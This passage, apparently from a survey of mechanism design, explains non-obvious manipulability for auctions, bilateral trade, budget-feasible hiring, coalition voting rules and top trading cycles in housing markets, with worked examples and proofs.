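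NOM makes efficiency possible. The mechanism can charge winners their reported values at most profiles, and the highest losing value when all the losers report the same amount. Shinozaki's condition here requires that the infimum of the prices at which a truthful person can win is 0. The mechanism meets this condition because the losers might all report 0, or the same amount close to 0.

Kurashita and Sakai describe this possibility as highly limited. If valuations vary continuously and there are at least two losers, the losers will almost never report the same amount, so winners will nearly always pay what they bid, as in a pay-as-bid auction.

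### One private number

Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade*, ask when a designer who has already decided who gets what can find payments that make the mechanism satisfy NOM. Suppose a person's only private information is her value $t$ per unit. At profile $x$ she receives an amount $a(x)$ and money $m(x)$, which is negative if she pays. She likes the outcome at $x$ at least as much as the outcome at $y$ if

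$$m(y) - m(x) \leq t\,\big(a(x) - a(y)\big).$$

The method treats profiles as points and draws an arrow from $x$ to $y$ for each inequality of this kind that the mechanism must satisfy. The inequality's right side is the arrow's length, which may be negative. Adding up the inequalities around a cycle of arrows cancels the payments, so the cycle's total length cannot be negative. Conversely, if no cycle has negative length, the shortest distances from a common starting point give payments that satisfy all the inequalities. Economists already used this technique, called cycle monotonicity, for strategy-proof mechanisms.

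For NOM, Archbold and colleagues let the designer choose, for each combination of a true value and a report, which list of other people's reports will produce the best case and which will produce the worst. One set of inequalities ensures that these lists do produce the best and worst cases. Another ensures that the best and worst cases from telling the truth are at least as good as those from any lie. With finitely many possible values, payments that satisfy these inequalities exist if and only if some choice of lists produces no negative cycle.

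The resulting condition is that one can pick a possible amount for each value so that the picks never fall as the value rises, as in their work on mechanisms with several steps. Strategy-proofness requires that the amounts never fall as the value rises for each fixed list of the others' reports.

We can see from the best-case half why NOM needs such picks. Let $a_j$ and $m_j$ be the amount and money in the best truthful case of a person with value $t_j$. Since no lie improves her best case,

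$$t_j a_j + m_j \geq t_j a_k + m_k \quad \text{and} \quad t_k a_k + m_k \geq t_k a_j + m_j.$$

Adding these gives $(t_j - t_k)(a_j - a_k) \geq 0$, so a higher value never goes with a smaller amount.

Archbold and colleagues state that the worst-case half alone also requires such picks, but this is not true with three or more possible values. Suppose a person's value is 1, 2 or 3. If she reports 1, she gets 1 unit and 2 euros. If she reports 2, she gets either 5 euros or 3 units, depending on the others' reports. If she reports 3, she gets 2 units. The picks cannot be non-decreasing, yet reporting truthfully always gives her the best worst case.

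| True value | Worst case if she reports 1 | If she reports 2 | If she reports 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The condition is still correct for NOM as a whole, because the best-case half requires it.

If the same list of other reports is best (or worst) whatever the person's true value, the picks also determine the payments. Let $a(u)$ be the amount picked for value $u$. If nobody receives money and a person with value 0 pays nothing, a person with value $t$ pays

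$$t\,a(t) - \int_0^t a(u)\,du$$

at the picked profile. In an auction for one object, we can pick "win" for every value in the best case, so the price is $t - t = 0$. In the worst case we can pick "lose" throughout, and the price is again 0. At all other profiles, the price only has to keep the person's gain between these two extremes.

In *Willy Wonka Mechanisms*, Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2024) define a bidder's golden ticket as a profile at which she wins for free, and her wooden spoon as a profile at which she loses. They prove that an auction whose welfare and revenue are always at least some positive fraction of the maximum total value satisfies NOM if and only if every bidder has a golden ticket and a wooden spoon, whatever her value.

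Golden tickets can cost the seller very little. The auction can charge winners their bids, except that the lowest winning bidder pays nothing at certain bid profiles with the maximum number of winners. If that maximum is $\tau$ and the auction chooses winners optimally, it collects at least $1 - 1/\tau$ of the highest possible revenue, or 90% when $\tau = 10$. By contrast, no strategy-proof auction for goods in unlimited supply, such as digital files, guarantees any fixed fraction of even the revenue from the best single price. The golden-ticket auction's guarantee again depends on bidders telling the truth, even though winners nearly always pay their bids.

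### A buyer and a seller

In bilateral trade, a seller has a private cost of producing an item and a buyer has a private value for it, both between 0 and 1. Efficiency requires trade exactly when the reported value is at least the reported cost. Weak budget balance requires that the seller receive no more than the buyer pays. Troyan and Morrill proved that every efficient, individually rational and weakly budget-balanced mechanism is obviously manipulable.

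Archbold and colleagues let the seller receive up to $\alpha$ times what the buyer pays, to see whether a subsidy would help. They find that no finite $\alpha$ is enough for the best-case half of NOM, while the worst-case half needs no subsidy.

For the best-case half, suppose there are finitely many possible reports, including 0 and 1. If both people report 0, they trade, and individual rationality means the buyer pays nothing. Any buyer might therefore get the item for free by reporting 0, so NOM requires that she might also get it for free by telling the truth. When the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives nothing, whatever $\alpha$ is, and a truthful seller accepts this only if her cost is 0. So whatever the buyer reports, she must get the item for free when the seller reports 0, which means a seller who reports 0 never receives anything. A seller whose cost is 0 could instead report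 1 and receive at least 1 when the buyer also reports 1, so she has an obvious manipulation.

The worst-case half causes no such conflict. A truthful person never loses, and the worst case is not trading, which leaves both people no worse off. Almost any lie may also lead to no trade. The exceptions are a buyer who reports 1 and a seller who reports 0, since they always trade. But that buyer has to pay at least 1 if the seller also reports 1, and that seller receives nothing if the buyer also reports 0. No lie guarantees a gain, so every efficient, individually rational and weakly budget-balanced mechanism satisfies the worst-case half.

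For example, the buyer could pay the cost the seller reports. This rule is strategy-proof for the buyer and needs no outside money. The seller can gain by overstating her cost, but she risks losing the sale.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known impossibility theorem for bilateral trade, assuming that people know the probabilities of each other's values and costs. If the values and costs are independent and their ranges overlap, no efficient and individually rational mechanism can make truthfulness optimal on average without outside money. Under NOM, people use no probabilities, and the conflict arises because the buyer's best case is a price of 0 and the seller's is a price of 1.

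"No finite subsidy" refers to the ratio of the two payments, not to an amount of money. If the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value, the mechanism is efficient and strategy-proof, and an outsider never contributes more than 1 per trade. But if the value is 1 and the cost is 0.001, the seller receives 1,000 times what the buyer pays.

The impossibility also depends on comparing best cases that can actually occur. Archbold and colleagues allow every number from 0 to 1 and compare suprema, and the impossibility fails under that definition. Suppose first that values and costs lie strictly between 0 and 1. When trade occurs, let the price be the seller's reported cost if the two reports add up to less than 1, and the buyer's reported value otherwise. A truthful buyer's price can come arbitrarily close to 0, and a truthful seller's arbitrarily close to 1, so neither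 can raise the supremum of their payoff by lying. The mechanism satisfies NOM, is efficient and individually rational, and needs no subsidy. If reports of 0 and 1 are also possible, a buyer who reports 1 must instead pay the seller's reported cost, unless that cost is 0, in which case she still pays 1.

A designer can instead give up efficiency. Archbold and colleagues show that, under a NOM mechanism without subsidies, all buyers who have any chance of trading face the same lowest possible price, whatever values they report.

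### Hiring with a fixed budget

In budget-feasible mechanism design, a buyer with a budget $B$ wants to hire the most valuable group of contractors she can afford. Each contractor has a private cost and must be paid at least that much if hired. In *Breaking Barriers, Finding Boundaries*, de Keijzer, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compare the value a mechanism guarantees with the value of the best group that is affordable at the reported costs. If a group's value is the sum of its members' values and computing time is unlimited, the highest possible guarantees are as follows.

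| Requirement | Without randomisation | With randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proofness | at most 41% | 50% |
| Worst-case half of NOM | 62% | 100% |
| Best-case half of NOM | 50% | 100% |
| NOM | 50% | 100% |

The best known strategy-proof mechanism without randomisation guarantees a third.

The 50% limit follows from an example with two equally valuable contractors. Suppose a mechanism always achieves more than half of the best value. If both contractors ask for $B$, it must hire one of them, say contractor 1, and pay her $B$. Since she can get $B$ by asking for it, the best-case condition requires that she can also get $B$ by truthfully reporting a cost of 0. When she reports 0, both contractors are affordable, so the mechanism must hire both. Paying her $B$ leaves no money for contractor 2, who will work for nothing only if his cost is 0. Contractor 1 must therefore get the whole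 budget when both report 0.

Contractor 2 can also get $B$ by asking for it, because the mechanism must hire both when contractor 1 reports 0. By the same argument, he too must get the whole budget when both report 0, which is impossible.

As in bilateral trade, this argument works only if the best case actually occurs. If costs can be any amount from 0 to $B$ and we compare suprema, a mechanism can hire both contractors whenever it can afford them and give the leftover money to the one with the higher cost, unless exactly one reports 0, in which case that contractor gets it. When it cannot afford both, it can hire one at his or her reported cost. This mechanism always hires the best affordable group, and it satisfies the best-case half because a truthful contractor's payment approaches $B$ as the other's cost approaches 0.

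De Keijzer and colleagues again use golden tickets and wooden spoons to reach 50%. If one contractor is worth at least as much as all the others together, the mechanism hires her and pays her $B$. Otherwise, each contractor with a cost below $B$ has a golden ticket and a wooden spoon. Her golden ticket is a list of the others' costs at which she gets the whole budget, and her wooden spoon is a list at which she gains nothing. At all other profiles, the mechanism hires the best affordable group and pays each member her reported cost.

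The randomised mechanism draws the golden tickets and wooden spoons at random from all possible cost lists. The probability that the actual reports match any of them is zero, so the mechanism achieves 100% in expectation. However, hired contractors almost always receive exactly what they ask for. A contractor with a cost of 20 gains nothing by reporting 20 but might gain 10 by asking for 30. If many contractors do this, the budget pays for fewer of them, and the guarantee does not count this loss because it takes the reported costs as true. De Keijzer and colleagues take no position on whether NOM is the right condition for people with limited reasoning ability.

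## Deviations agreed by a coalition

The plurality election with three voters satisfies NOM because no single voter can stop a candidate from winning, but two voters acting together can. Suppose one ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ last, and another ranks $b$ first, $c$ second and $a$ last. If both vote truthfully, the third voter can still make any candidate win, including $a$, which wins a three-way tie. If the first two agree to vote for $b$, $b$ is certain to win. Both prefer $b$ to $a$, so they can see the advantage of the agreement without knowing anything about the third ballot.

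Many rules pass the individual test only because one person has little influence. In November 2026, Arribillaga and colleagues extended the test to coalitions in voting, and Doi and colleagues independently did the same in housing markets.

### The joint test

Let $C$ be a coalition whose members know each other's preferences and can commit to a joint report $P_C$. They know nothing about what the outsiders will report. The option set of their joint report is

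$$O(P_C) = \{\, f(P_C, P_{-C}) : P_{-C} \text{ is any list of reports by the outsiders} \,\}.$$

Let $T$ be the option set of the members' true preferences and $L$ the option set of a joint misreport. The misreport is an obvious group manipulation if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some $x$ in $T$ is worse for every member than every outcome in $L$.
- Some $y$ in $L$ is better for every member than every outcome in $T$.

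In the example, $T$ is $\{a, b, c\}$ and $L$ is $\{b\}$, so the first condition holds with $x = a$. One of the two voters still votes truthfully, but her promise to do so is part of the agreement. A rule is "not obviously manipulable by groups" (NOMG) if it gives no coalition an opportunity of this kind.

The joint definition requires the members to agree on which outcome is bad. An earlier version of the voting paper compared each member's own worst outcomes. Suppose two members rank the alternatives $y, z, x$ and $x, z, y$. Telling the truth could lead to $x$ or $y$, and a lie leads to $z$ for certain. The lie improves each member's worst case, but it never helps both at once, because one of them loses her favourite either way. Under the joint definition, this lie is not an obvious group manipulation. As with individuals, the obvious group manipulations are exactly those that help the coalition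 in at least one case under every rule with the same option sets.

For a coalition of one voter, the definition is the same as Troyan and Morrill's, because we can always take $x$ to be the worst outcome of telling the truth and $y$ to be the best outcome of the lie.

A coalition of the whole electorate has no outsiders, so each joint report leads to exactly one outcome. Both conditions then require everyone to prefer the outcome of the lie to that of the truth. Under an onto rule, the electorate can bring about any alternative with some joint report, so the electorate has no obvious manipulation exactly when the rule is efficient. NOMG therefore rules out the perverse rule that elects the candidate with fewer votes, since that rule elects $b$ when everybody votes for $a$.

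A rule is group strategy-proof if, whatever the outsiders report, no coalition has a joint misreport that helps all its members. Every group strategy-proof rule is NOMG. Suppose the first condition holds, and take outsiders' reports for which the truth leads to $x$. The lie then gives every member something better, so the rule is not group strategy-proof. If the second condition holds, the same argument works with outsiders' reports for which the lie leads to $y$.

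### Two alternatives

With two alternatives, an efficient rule is NOMG if and only if every coalition smaller than the whole electorate that can force an alternative can do so by voting unanimously for it. This condition fails for the efficient rule under which $b$ wins if voter 1 votes for $b$ and voter 2 votes for $a$, and voter 3 decides in all other cases. If voters 1 and 2 both prefer $b$, they have an obvious group manipulation, because they can guarantee $b$ by having voter 2 vote for $a$, whereas voter 3 decides if they both vote truthfully.

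The condition still allows some strange rules. Let the number of voters be odd and at least three, and let $b$ win if an odd number of them vote for it. This parity rule is efficient, since voters who all agree get what they want. It is also NOMG, because no coalition short of all the voters can force an outcome: a single outsider can always change the result by switching her vote. Yet with three voters, $b$ loses when exactly two vote for it, and either of them could make it win by voting for $a$.

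### Tops-only rules and dictatorship

For tops-only rules, Arribillaga and Bonifacio showed that NOM requires every individual veto to be strong. The corresponding condition for coalitions is that a coalition that can veto $x$ with some report must veto $x$ with every report in which no member names $x$. An efficient tops-only rule is NOMG if and only if every coalition smaller than the whole electorate meets this condition.

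Suppose a coalition violates the condition. Then one report leaves $x$ open although no member names $x$, and another report excludes $x$. Suppose also that the first report names the members' true first choices and that they all rank $x$ last. They can then exclude $x$ by switching to the second report.

In the earlier committee example, the chair's first choice wins unless both other members name $a$. This rule satisfies NOM. But suppose the other two members rank $c$ first, $a$ second and $b$ last. If they truthfully name $c$, the chair may choose $b$, whereas they can guarantee $a$ by both naming it.

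It turns out that no rule of this kind survives unless one voter decides everything:

*With three or more alternatives, an onto, tops-only rule is NOMG if and only if it is dictatorial.*

A dictatorship satisfies NOMG because a coalition can change the outcome only if it includes the dictator, who already gets her favourite. The four-step proof of the converse uses only efficiency and the veto condition, both of which follow from NOMG.

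The first step is to find, for each possible winner, a small group that can elect it when nobody else names it. Suppose $a$ wins at some profile, and call the voters who name it its supporters. There is at least one, because the rule is efficient. Among the profiles at which $a$ wins and all its supporters come from this original group, pick one with the fewest supporters, and let $K$ be the set of supporters there. We claim that $a$ wins whenever all of $K$ name it and nobody else does. If $K$ is the whole electorate, this follows from efficiency. Otherwise, $a$ won at the chosen profile although the voters outside $K$ did not name it. Their joint report there does not exclude $a$, so by the veto condition none of their joint reports can. For any joint report in which they don't name $a$, some joint report by $K$ must therefore elect $a$. Every member of $K$ must name $a$ in that report,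 since otherwise $a$ would have won with fewer supporters.

Next, the supporters of two different winners always have a member in common. Suppose instead that $x$ wins at one profile and $z$ at another, and no voter supports both. The first step gives two disjoint groups, $K$ of supporters of $x$ and $L$ of supporters of $z$. Consider a profile where everyone in $K$ names $x$, everyone in $L$ names $z$, and everyone else names a third alternative. By the first step, both $x$ and $z$ must win, which is impossible.

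Therefore $K$ can force $a$ whatever the others report. If another alternative $z$ won while everyone in $K$ named $a$, all of $z$'s supporters would be outside $K$. But $a$ can also win with exactly $K$ as its supporters, so the two winners would have no supporter in common.

Finally, suppose a coalition could gain by changing the outcome from $a$ to $y$. All its members prefer $y$ to $a$, so none truthfully names $a$, and none belongs to $K$. The voters in $K$ therefore still name $a$, so $a$ still wins. No coalition can gain, so the rule is group strategy-proof, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it has a dictator.

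The second step needs a third alternative, so the argument doesn't apply to the parity rule. It also depends on the universal domain. Suppose an odd number of voters, at least three, have single-peaked preferences over $a$, $b$ and $c$, in that order. Let $c$ win if everyone names it, let $a$ win if an odd number of voters name it, and let $b$ win otherwise. Arribillaga and colleagues show that this rule is NOMG on the restricted domain. It isn't strategy-proof, because if exactly two voters name $a$ and the rest name $b$, either of the two can make $a$ win by naming $b$.

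The dictatorship theorem covered only monotonic tops-only rules when Pivato (2026) announced a talk on this work in the *Online Social Choice and Welfare Seminar* in April. Under these rules, roughly, more support never makes a winner lose. The final proof does not need this assumption.

Massó, Neme and Arribillaga (2025), in *Group obvious strategy-proofness*, extend Li's obvious strategy-proofness to groups and find that exactly the same rules satisfy the group version. Li's condition is so demanding that a rule satisfying it for individuals also protects against groups, whereas NOM leaves coalitions many ways to manipulate.

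### Majorities and the voting cycle

A rule satisfies the majority criterion if an alternative wins whenever more than half of the voters rank it first. Plurality, instant runoff and all Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy it. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, with at least three voters and at least three alternatives, every rule that satisfies the criterion, including those that use whole rankings, is obviously manipulable by groups, except possibly when there are exactly four voters and three alternatives.

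To see why, divide the voters into three groups, each with fewer than half of the votes, and give them these preferences:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| Group 2 | $b$ | $c$ | $a$ |
| Group 3 | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ |

Suppose the rule selects $a$. Groups 2 and 3 both prefer $c$ to $a$ and together form a majority. If they all rank $c$ first, $c$ wins whatever group 1 does. If they are truthful, $a$ is a possible outcome, since it wins when group 1 is also truthful. The misreport is therefore an obvious group manipulation. If the rule selects $b$, groups 1 and 3 can force $a$ in the same way, and if it selects $c$, groups 1 and 2 can force $b$. Every voter ranks any further alternatives below these three, and so prefers $a$ to them.

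Four voters cannot form three groups of this kind, because one group would have two members and the other two groups together would have only two of the four votes. If there are four alternatives, the voters can form a longer cycle by ranking them $abcd$, $bcda$, $cdab$ and $dabc$. Whichever alternative wins, three of the four voters prefer the one before it in the cycle and can force it. With only three alternatives, neither construction works for four voters.

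One could argue that the result is more about majorities than about the rules. In the cycle, a majority prefers some other alternative to whichever one wins, and the majority criterion is meant to let a united majority get its way. The theorem also shows that the majority can recognise its opportunity to do so without seeing the other ballots.

### Four voters and three candidates

In the exceptional case, some familiar rules are immune to obvious manipulation by every coalition. Take a scoring rule with scores $(1, t, 0)$ and a fixed order for breaking ties. With four voters and three candidates, it is NOMG if and only if

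$$\tfrac12 \leq t < \tfrac23.$$

Borda's rule, with $t = \tfrac12$, is just inside the range.

If $t$ is below $\tfrac12$, two voters who rank the same candidate last can stop it from winning by agreeing on which candidate to rank first. Suppose ties go to the earliest letter, and one voter ranks the candidates $a, b, c$ while another ranks them $b, a, c$. If both report truthfully and the other two voters report $c, a, b$ and $c, b, a$, then $c$ wins with 2 points against $1 + 2t$ each for $a$ and $b$. If the first two both report $a, b, c$ instead, then $a$ gets at least 2 points whatever the other two report. Since $c$ gets at most 2 and loses a tie with $a$, it cannot win.

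If $t$ is at least $\tfrac23$ but below 1, three voters can gain when one of them moves their shared second choice to last place. Suppose all three rank the candidates $b, a, c$ and the fourth voter reports $a, c, b$. If the three report truthfully, $a$ has $3t + 1$ points and $b$ has 3, so $a$ wins, though only by the tie-break when $t = \tfrac23$. If one of the three reports $b, c, a$, then $a$ gets at most $2t + 1$ points and $c$ at most $t + 1$, whatever the fourth voter reports. Both totals are less than 3, so $b$ is certain to win. When $t = 1$, the rule is inefficient.

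Between these limits, a single voter cannot exclude any candidate. Two voters can exclude a candidate only if both report that candidate as their last choice. If both truly rank it last, their truthful ballots already exclude it whenever the tie-break allows them to. Three voters cannot gain even if they know the fourth ballot. Suppose they all prefer $y$ to the truthful winner $x$. Each truthful ballot gives $y$ at least $1 - t$ more points than $x$, so the three together give it at least $3(1-t)$ more, which exceeds 1. The fourth voter can give $x$ at most 1 more point than $y$, so $x$ could not have won.

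In this small election, Borda's rule is also Condorcet-consistent. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a candidate who beats both others has at least 6 points, because at least three voters prefer that candidate to each rival. No rival can have more than 5. The theorem about majorities does not settle whether Borda's rule is NOMG in larger elections, because the rule often violates the majority criterion there. For example, with five voters and three candidates, a candidate ranked first by three voters and last by two has 6 points, but a rival ranked second by those three and first by the other two has 7. Arribillaga and colleagues leave open which scoring rules are NOMG in general.

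### How large the coalition must be

A rule that fails NOMG may still be safe if only a very large coalition can exploit it. Under the majority criterion, a coalition with fewer than half the votes never has an obvious manipulation, because the outsiders can elect any alternative no matter what the coalition reports. Outside the exceptional case, some coalition with a bare majority always has an obvious manipulation.

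For an odd number of voters, the threshold is therefore the same for plurality, instant runoff and every Condorcet-consistent rule, so it doesn't help a designer choose among them. For an even number, exactly half of the voters is enough under some rules, including plurality. Suppose two of four voters rank the candidates $c, a, b$. If both vote for $c$ and the others vote for $b$, then $b$ wins the tie. If both vote for $a$ instead, $a$ is certain to be elected because it wins every tie.

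The table gives the smallest coalition with an obvious manipulation, assuming at least three alternatives.

| Rule | Smallest coalition | With nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | half of the voters, rounded up | 5 |
| Median of the first choices, $n$ odd | $(n+1)/2$ | 5 |
| Voting by quota, quota $q$ for every object | the smaller of $q$ and $n-q+1$ | 2 if $q = 2$, 5 if $q = 5$ |
| One voter decides unless all the others agree on something else | $n-1$ | 8 |
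| Dictatorship | none | none |

The fourth rule in the table shows how much protection an efficient tops-only rule can offer without a dictator. If all voters except the privileged one have different favourites but the same last choice, they can avoid it by agreeing on one of the favourites. Any smaller coalition leaves out at least two voters and has no obvious manipulation. But the rule does this by giving one voter nearly all the power, so its large threshold alone is not a reason to adopt it.

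If efficiency is not required, a rule can prevent obvious manipulation by every coalition smaller than the whole electorate. One such rule numbers the alternatives from 0 to $m-1$, adds up the numbers that the voters name, and selects the alternative whose number is the remainder when the sum is divided by $m$. Any single voter outside a coalition can bring about any alternative, so the coalition cannot exclude any of them. This rule extends the parity rule to more than two alternatives, and it is no more sensible as a way to make decisions.

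For voting by quota, the threshold distinguishes rules that NOM does not. More generally, apart from dictatorships, voting by committees resists obvious manipulation by coalitions of up to $k$ members exactly when no such coalition can force an object in or keep it out. Simple majority on each object gives the greatest protection. The threshold for a quota rule equals the number of other ballots that Yoshimura found a voter must know to manipulate safely.

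Median voter schemes, which add $n-1$ fixed ballots to the first choices, have a more complicated threshold. Let $L$ be the number of fixed ballots within one step of the lowest alternative, $H$ the number within one step of the highest, and $E$ the number exactly at either end. The largest protected coalition has

$$\min\{L,\, H,\, E+1\}$$

members. If the fixed ballots are all at the ends, this is simply the number at the end that has fewer.

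The term $E+1$ has no counterpart in the individual test. Suppose three people choose a low, medium or high budget, and both fixed ballots are at medium. From best to worst, one person ranks the budgets low, high, medium, and another ranks them high, low, medium. If these two vote truthfully, their votes lie on opposite sides of medium, so medium wins whatever the third person reports. If both vote for low instead, low wins when the third person also votes for low. Both prefer low to medium, so their best case improves.

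With at least four alternatives, no median voter scheme rules out obvious manipulations by coalitions of half the voters or more. With three alternatives, some schemes rule them out for coalitions of any size below two thirds of the voters. For example, with five voters and fixed ballots at low, medium, medium and high, no coalition of three has an obvious manipulation, although such a coalition does have one under plurality. Letting the fixed ballots depend on who the voters are doesn't raise either limit, unless the scheme is dictatorial.

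### Top trading cycles

In housing markets, almost every reasonable mechanism satisfies individual NOM. But Doi and colleagues prove that top trading cycles is the only mechanism on the universal domain that is individually rational, pair-efficient and NOMG, the version of NOM for coalitions.

To illustrate that mechanism, suppose four people each own the house with their own number and have the following preferences. Houses not shown come lower in a person's ranking.

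| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | house 2 | house 1 | |
| Person 2 | house 3 | house 2 | |
| Person 3 | house 1 | house 4 | house 3 |
| Person 4 | house 3 | house 4 | |

Person 1 points to person 2, who owns her favourite house. Person 2 points to person 3, and person 3 points to person 1. These three trade and leave. Person 4 also pointed to person 3, but house 3 is gone, so she keeps house 4.

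Person 2 could help person 4 by ranking house 1 first. Person 2 would then swap with person 1, and persons 3 and 4 would swap with each other, giving person 4 her favourite, house 3. But person 2 would end up with house 1, which she likes less than her own house.

Top trading cycles is group strategy-proof because help of this kind always leaves someone in the coalition worse off. When everyone is truthful, the first coalition member to leave gets her favourite of the remaining houses. The people who leave before her are all outsiders, and they form the same cycles whatever the coalition reports, so no member can get their houses. She therefore cannot gain.

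This argument establishes weak group strategy-proofness, meaning that a joint lie never makes every member better off. Under the strong version, a lie that helps one member always hurts another. Sandholtz and Tai (2024), in *Group incentive compatibility in a market with indivisible goods*, prove both. The four-person example is theirs, and they use it to correct a step in Charles Bird's original 1984 proof. Bird had claimed that person 4 could gain only if someone in an earlier cycle asked for a house from a later one, but in the example person 4 gains when person 2 asks for a house from her own cycle.

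Top trading cycles also produces the only outcome in the core, the set of outcomes where no group could trade its own houses among its members so that some gain and none lose. This fact is central to the proof by Doi and colleagues. Suppose a mechanism has the required properties but chooses a different outcome at some profile. Some group could then do better by trading among its members. Suppose each member now reports the house she would get in that trade as her first choice and her own house as her second.

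By individual rationality, each member gets one of these two houses whatever the outsiders report, so the group's houses stay within the group. The mechanism must also be efficient, because NOMG rules out joint lies by the whole market, so it carries out the trade. The lie therefore guarantees every member a house at least as good as the one they get in one possible outcome of truthful reporting, and guarantees some members a better one, so it is an obvious group manipulation.

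The definition here counts lies that help only some members of the coalition, as long as none lose. In voting with strict preferences over alternatives, nobody is indifferent between two different outcomes, so the two papers' definitions coincide. In a housing market, a person is indifferent between all outcomes that give her the same house, and she may be willing to lie for someone else's benefit.

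In this setting, a strategy-proof rule can therefore violate NOMG. Suppose person 1 always keeps her own house, and persons 2 and 3 swap theirs if and only if person 1 reports that she prefers house 3 to house 2. Nobody can gain by lying, because person 1's house never changes and the other two have no influence. But if person 2 wants to swap and person 1 truly prefers house 2 to house 3, person 1 can lie to make the swap happen and still keep her own house. Persons 1 and 2 then have an obvious group manipulation.

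A mechanism can also be NOMG without being strategy-proof. Suppose three people either keep their own houses or all trade in a fixed cycle, and they trade if an odd number of them report that they would like to. As under the parity rule, anyone outside a coalition can change the outcome, so a coalition of one or two people can't recognise a profitable lie. All three together can never help one of them without hurting another. But a person who wants the trade can sometimes bring it about by reporting that she doesn't. The mechanism doesn't contradict the theorem, because it can force people to give up houses they would rather keep.

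Ekici (2024) had already shown in *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects* that top trading cycles is the only individually rational, pair-efficient and strategy-proof mechanism. The newer theorem does not generalise this result, because neither incentive condition implies the other. It does generalise a 2001 result by Koji Takamiya, which used group strategy-proofness and, instead of pair efficiency, the weaker condition that every assignment of houses be possible. Doi and colleagues show that NOMG can replace group strategy-proofness in that result too. Their theorem with pair efficiency also holds when all preferences are single-dipped, although top trading cycles cannot produce every assignment on that domain.

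### One deviator who knows her group

*Non-obvious Manipulability with Groups in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets* (Demoor, Jané-Ballarín and colleagues, 2026) also uses groups, but only one person deviates at a time. People are divided into fixed groups, and each person knows the reports of her own group but not those of outsiders. Holding her group's other reports fixed, she compares the best case from telling the truth with the best case from lying, and does the same for the worst cases. The resulting condition is strategy-proofness when everyone belongs to one group, and NOM when each person is in a group of her own.

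A further requirement, group rationality, is that each person does at least as well as she would if her group ran top trading cycles among its own members. The motivation comes from kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. As exchange programmes expanded, hospitals began to share only the patient-donor pairs that were hard to match. A hospital has less reason to withhold the others if joining the larger exchange can't hurt its patients.

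Ordinary top trading cycles doesn't give this guarantee. Suppose persons 1 and 2 form a group, person 3 is on her own, and their preferences are as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | house 3 | house 2 | house 1 |
| Person 2 | house 3 | house 1 | house 2 |
| Person 3 | house 2 | house 1 | house 3 |

Under top trading cycles, persons 2 and 3 swap houses, and person 1 keeps house 1. If person 1's group had traded alone, she would have received house 2.

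Demoor and colleagues propose running top trading cycles in stages, first within each group, then possibly within larger unions of groups, and finally among everyone. Each person enters a new stage with the house they got in the previous one. In the example, persons 1 and 2 first swap houses. Person 1 then trades house 2 for house 3, and person 2 is left with house 1.

Person 2 can do better by reporting that she prefers her own house to house 1. She then keeps house 2 in the first stage and trades it for house 3 in the second. But she cannot recognise this from what she knows. Given person 1's report, she gets house 1 or house 3 if she tells the truth, depending on person 3, and house 2 or house 3 if she lies. Lying leaves her best case unchanged and makes her worst case worse.

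All the staged mechanisms are efficient and group rational, and they satisfy NOM with groups. Other mechanisms also have these three properties, but every mechanism that has them gives each person the same best and worst cases for any given reports by her group. Her worst case is the house she would get from trading within the group. The properties do not determine the outcomes between these extremes, and a mechanism with the same extremes may still fail NOM with groups.

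The staged mechanism in the example fails the test of Doi and colleagues, because people from different groups can also make agreements. If persons 2 and 3 each rank the other's house first and their own second, they are certain to swap. Person 2 then gets house 3 instead of house 1, and person 3 gets house 2, which she would have got anyway.
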